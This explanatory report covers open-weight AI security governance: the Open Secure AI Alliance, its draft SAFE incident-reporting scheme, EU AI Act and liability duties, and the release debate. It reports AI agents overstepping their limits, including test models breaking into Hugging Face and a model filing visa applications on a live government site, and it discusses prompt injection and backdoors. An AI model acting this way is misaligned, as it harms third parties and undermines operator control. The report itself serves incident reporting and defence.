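The Open Secure AI Alliance is the largest attempt so far to supply shared security for open models. NVIDIA launched it on July 27, 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its test models had broken into Hugging Face. The news site The Stack also connects the launch to the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the frontier.

Early membership counts differ. *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) counted nearly 40 companies at the launch, while *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) counted about two dozen founders and more than 120 members a week later. NVIDIA has since lengthened its list of "inaugural partners", which now includes Amazon, although it did not join until August.

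The alliance's members include Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Hugging Face, Mistral and the vLLM project. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined by August 4. Another gap matters more to a self-hosting company: NVIDIA's list in late October included none of the companies behind Llama, Gemma, gpt-oss, DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM or Kimi. The alliance can improve the tools around those models, but it has no authority over the publishers, who would have to correct the weights.

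When the Open Secure AI Alliance launched, critics objected that it had no charter or defined workstreams, so outsiders couldn't tell who would decide what or by when. Alan Shimel, who runs the technology publisher Techstrong, wrote that it needed "one neutral home" (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*). Muncaster quotes security executives who had other doubts. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam wanted the main frontier developers involved, and he wanted agreed rules on liability when an agent exceeds its instructions. Gene Moody of Action1 pointed out that anyone running a model in isolation can remove its safety controls.

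On September 2, NVIDIA responded to the demand for a neutral host by moving the alliance to the Linux Foundation, which issued a formal announcement on September 14 (Linux Foundation, 2026). Vaughan-Nichols expects companies to contribute more readily now that NVIDIA no longer controls the project. The move didn't settle who makes decisions. In September, the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, described its aims and invited members to join, but it showed no charter or board.

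The alliance's output so far is its members' tools and one draft proposal. Several of the tools, including Cedar and SPIFFE, are older than the alliance. Others, such as Mistral's Shieldstral, are new, and a company can use them whether or not the alliance lasts. None of the tools warns users about a faulty model.

### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

The draft proposal comes closer to a warning system. On August 4, alliance members published a request for comments on the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential channel for reporting AI security incidents and near misses. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the proposal. SAFE would look for control failures that recur across companies and publish tests, detection rules and configurations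 to prevent them. It would treat open and closed models alike, and no single vendor would control its findings.

Members would have to report an incident if an AI system broke into someone else's system, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it was not authorised. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the proposed deadlines.

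| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

If the purchasing company joins and its assistant emails the price list to a stranger, the company would have to report this even if the model had followed a hidden instruction, because under the draft "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". It would also have to preserve the prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials involved. Most of that evidence will be gone if the company notices the leak after two months, as Anthropic did with the police tip, but deletes prompt text after a week. A company that joins should therefore keep full records longer for agents that can send data out, and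 accept the extra exposure.

Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) adds that reviews would examine whether a cloud, data or tool supplier had undermined controls the company assumed were working. Possible recommendations include blocking outbound traffic by default and automatically stopping an agent when it is unclear what the agent is allowed to do.

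The duty to notify affected organisations makes sense when an agent has broken into one known company. It is harder to carry out when the cause is a flaw in open weights, because every company running the same file is affected and nobody has a list of them.

SAFE's designers compare it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots confidentially report mistakes and close calls. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports to NASA within ten days, and its rules bar it from using the reports to punish the pilot, except in cases of accidents or crimes. SAFE has no such safe harbour, as Axios notes, and this is its biggest weakness. Hoefer explains that a candid report of what engineers knew and which safeguard failed would help prevent the next incident, but would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. In August, before any company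 had to file a report, NVIDIA's deputy security chief told Axios there had been "very little pushback" from companies.

SAFE still appears to be a draft. The alliance's website listed it as a current request for comments in September, and no revised text, start date or incident review seems to have appeared by early December.

### What EU law asks of a company that runs a model

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on it and the deployer who uses that system. If a company builds an assistant on an open-weight model and puts it into use under its own name, it is probably both provider and deployer of the system, even if it never changes the model's weights.

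The Act's open-source exemptions mostly help publishers. A publisher that releases a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that other providers must give regulators and companies building on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also exclude licences that forbid commercial use or limit the number of users, as Llama's does.

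This exemption disadvantages the deployer because it removes a publisher's duty to explain the model's abilities and limits, which the deployer then has to find out by testing. A second exemption covers whole AI systems released under free licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules. It doesn't cover a company's internal assistant that has no such licence.

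#### When a modification makes a company the provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if its training used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Training a model with *N* parameters on *T* tokens takes roughly 6NT operations. If the company trains all the weights, N is the same in both cases and cancels out:

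(6 × N × T_company) / (6 × N × T_original) = T_company / T_original

A company therefore reaches the limit when it trains on about a third as many tokens as the developer did. If the developer used 15 trillion tokens, the limit is 5 trillion. A support team that fine-tunes on 50 million tokens of old tickets is 100,000 times below that. If a company doesn't know how much computing power the original training took, the guidelines set the limit at a third of a fixed threshold, and that threshold is 10²³ operations for an ordinary model. A company that exceeded the limit would have to provide documentation only for its modification.

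Changing a model's purpose is much more likely to add duties. If the personnel department uses the purchasing assistant's model to rank job applicants, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it hasn't trained anything.

#### Duties and dates

| Duty | Date in the Act as adopted | When it concerns the purchasing company |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work | February 2, 2025 | Always |
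| Make sure staff understand the AI they use | February 2, 2025 | Always |
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | August 2, 2026 | If couriers write to the assistant directly |
| Label deepfakes and some AI-written text on public matters | August 2, 2026 | If it publishes such material |
| Oversee high-risk systems, keep their logs and report serious incidents | August 2, 2026 | If it uses a model to rank job applicants, for example |

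In November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening the duty to train staff and postponing the high-risk rules, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. A company has to check the amended text before relying on the original dates.

Under the high-risk rules, a deployer must report a serious incident to the system's provider. If it can't reach the provider, it must inform the authorities in the provider's place. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. By the earlier breach calculation, a breach would expose 26 times as much full prompt text if the company kept it for 26 weeks instead of one, so the company should check which events the log has to include before storing entire conversations.

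The Act's other incident duty falls on developers of models with systemic risk. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report but may not cover future incidents. A company running a 3-billion-parameter model has no such duty. However, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies wherever the model runs, so the company must tell its data protection authority within 72 hours if a leak of personal data could harm people.

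### Who pays for the damage

If the assistant emails one courier's prices to another, the injured courier will seek compensation from the company running the assistant, which will have trouble passing the claim on to the model's developer. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences both disclaim liability. Apache 2.0 also makes the user responsible for deciding whether the work is suitable, and lets anyone who redistributes it sell a warranty at their own risk. Meta's Llama licence goes further by requiring the user to cover Meta's losses if a third party sues over the user's use of the model.

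Courts may not enforce every disclaimer, particularly where the publisher acted deliberately or with gross negligence. A company would still have to prove what the publisher did, perhaps in a foreign court. Buying a supported version from a vendor that accepts some liability, or insuring the risk, is more realistic than suing the publisher.

Companies that sell products that contain an AI model face a new liability risk in the EU. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into its own product can be liable for the software's defects. The directive provides compensation for individuals, so it matters little for an assistant that only a company's own staff use.

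### The state of US proposals

US proposals on frontier AI concentrate on developers. The three main bills are still before Congress or in draft, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) from the news site Transformer. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It is unrelated to the alliance's SAFE, a voluntary information-sharing scheme with no legal force.

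The executive branch has moved faster. In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that it has since put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process. NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, including a channel for reporting near misses.

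Those practices define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. An example is the Anthropic model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when its practice form failed to load. Actions that an attacker directs through prompt injection generally don't qualify, so the purchasing assistant's leaked price list would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident under the federal definition, though SAFE's draft would cover it. A backdoor is harder to classify because an attacker planted it but doesn't have to be present when it acts.

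### The dispute over releasing weights

In July 2026, Microsoft circulated a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which defended open weights as a source of resilience and a check on concentrated power. Red Hat says it signed because broad access to defensive tools spreads security throughout software development.

The alliance's launch statement argues that defenders who can run a capable model themselves don't lose it when a provider's filter refuses their work, as Hugging Face's responders found. It adds that if every hospital and bank depended on a few closed providers, one provider's failure or change of terms would affect all of them. It also argues that keeping weights closed doesn't stop determined attackers from obtaining strong AI, so broad restrictions would mainly deprive defenders of it. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument, but that doesn't make it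 wrong. The claim that openness lets defenders inspect a model is weaker, because today's detectors can't certify the weights of large models as clean.

The Stack reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company did not join the alliance because open-weight models could be used as weapons, and that he called for mandatory safety testing of all AI models. The objection is strongest for mistakes that nobody can reverse. A closed vendor can withdraw a model if it discovers a dangerous ability after release, but a publisher of weights has to judge the risk correctly beforehand, even though people will keep finding new ways to use or modify the model. Anthropic sells closed models, so it also has a commercial interest in raising the objection.

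A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a released model turns out to enable harm worth *h* per month, and a share *a* of that harm would happen anyway because attackers have other models. If the model stays in use for *t* months, the release adds

extra harm = h × (1 − a) × t

A vendor might withdraw a closed model after one month, while attackers might use open weights for three years. Amodei's argument rests on how long attackers can use a model. The alliance's statement implies that attackers could do almost as much harm without the model, and that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. If attackers could do 95% of the harm anyway, three years of open weights would add less than two months' worth. If they could do only 20% of it, open weights would add almost 29 months' worth. Neither side has published a measurement of this share, which would be different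 for each ability and would rise as other models caught up.

Tiered release is meant to keep some of the benefits of both open and closed release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes options ranging from fully closed models, through staged, hosted and API access, to downloadable and fully open ones. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing four sizes between February and November so that it could watch for misuse before releasing the largest. A developer could start with an API, then give the weights to vetted defenders under contract, and publish them only after outside testing.

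A staged release gives people time to find flaws while the developer can still withdraw the model. If a flaw is equally likely to be found on any day and takes *m* days to find on average, people will find a fraction 1 − e^(−s/m) of these flaws in a first stage of *s* days. With m = 60, they find 78% in 90 days. However, fewer people can examine a model before its weights are public, and nobody can test derivatives that don't exist yet. If that raises m to 180, they find only 39% in the same period. Vetted defenders can also leak the weights, which would end the staged release early.

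The two camps agree more about testing than about release. The alliance's statement calls for "rigorous evaluation" alongside openness, and Amodei asked for testing of all models, including closed ones. A government could require tests before release without banning open weights, but it would have to decide what happens when a model fails them.

Muncaster reported in July that the Trump administration was considering restricting access to Chinese open-weight models. Like the limits that Chinese regulators were considering, a US restriction could cut self-hosting companies off from corrected versions of the models they run, even if those companies would never misuse a model.

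### What central governance could fix

Suppose a publisher announces a serious flaw. The share of affected deployments that are safe a month later is roughly

share made safe = heard × matched × replaced

If the owners of 50% of deployments learn of a flaw, 60% of those owners realise that they run the model or a derivative of it, and 80% of those replace it, only 24% of deployments are safe. These numbers are invented, but they show what a central body could change. A single warning list that reached every owner would double the share of safe deployments to 48%. If each warning also included hashes of the faulty files and their known derivatives, and 90% of owners then realised that they were affected, the share would rise to 72%.

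An existing body such as the CVE Program or CERT/CC could run that list, and Hugging Face could show the list's warnings on every affected page. A shared response team like Akrites could prepare corrected versions of popular models whose publishers have lost interest, though without the training data it might only be able to repair them partially. A safe harbour for people who report flaws needs legislation, because an industry alliance can't bind courts or prosecutors. Binding rules on who pays when an agent causes harm also need legislation.

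No central body could reach the remaining 28%. Some copies would be on servers without an internet connection, some on laptops, and some inside merged models whose makers kept no record. Attackers would keep a version because it was dangerous. A central body also couldn't retrieve data that a faulty model had already sent out, or force a publisher to comply in a country that didn't recognise its authority.

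Until such a list exists, each company has to collect the warnings itself. The owner of a deployment should follow the publisher's model page and security notices, the advisories for the inference server, and any third party whose quantised copy the company uses. Someone should check every month whether the publisher still answers security reports. If the publisher has stopped, the company should start testing a replacement while the old model still works.
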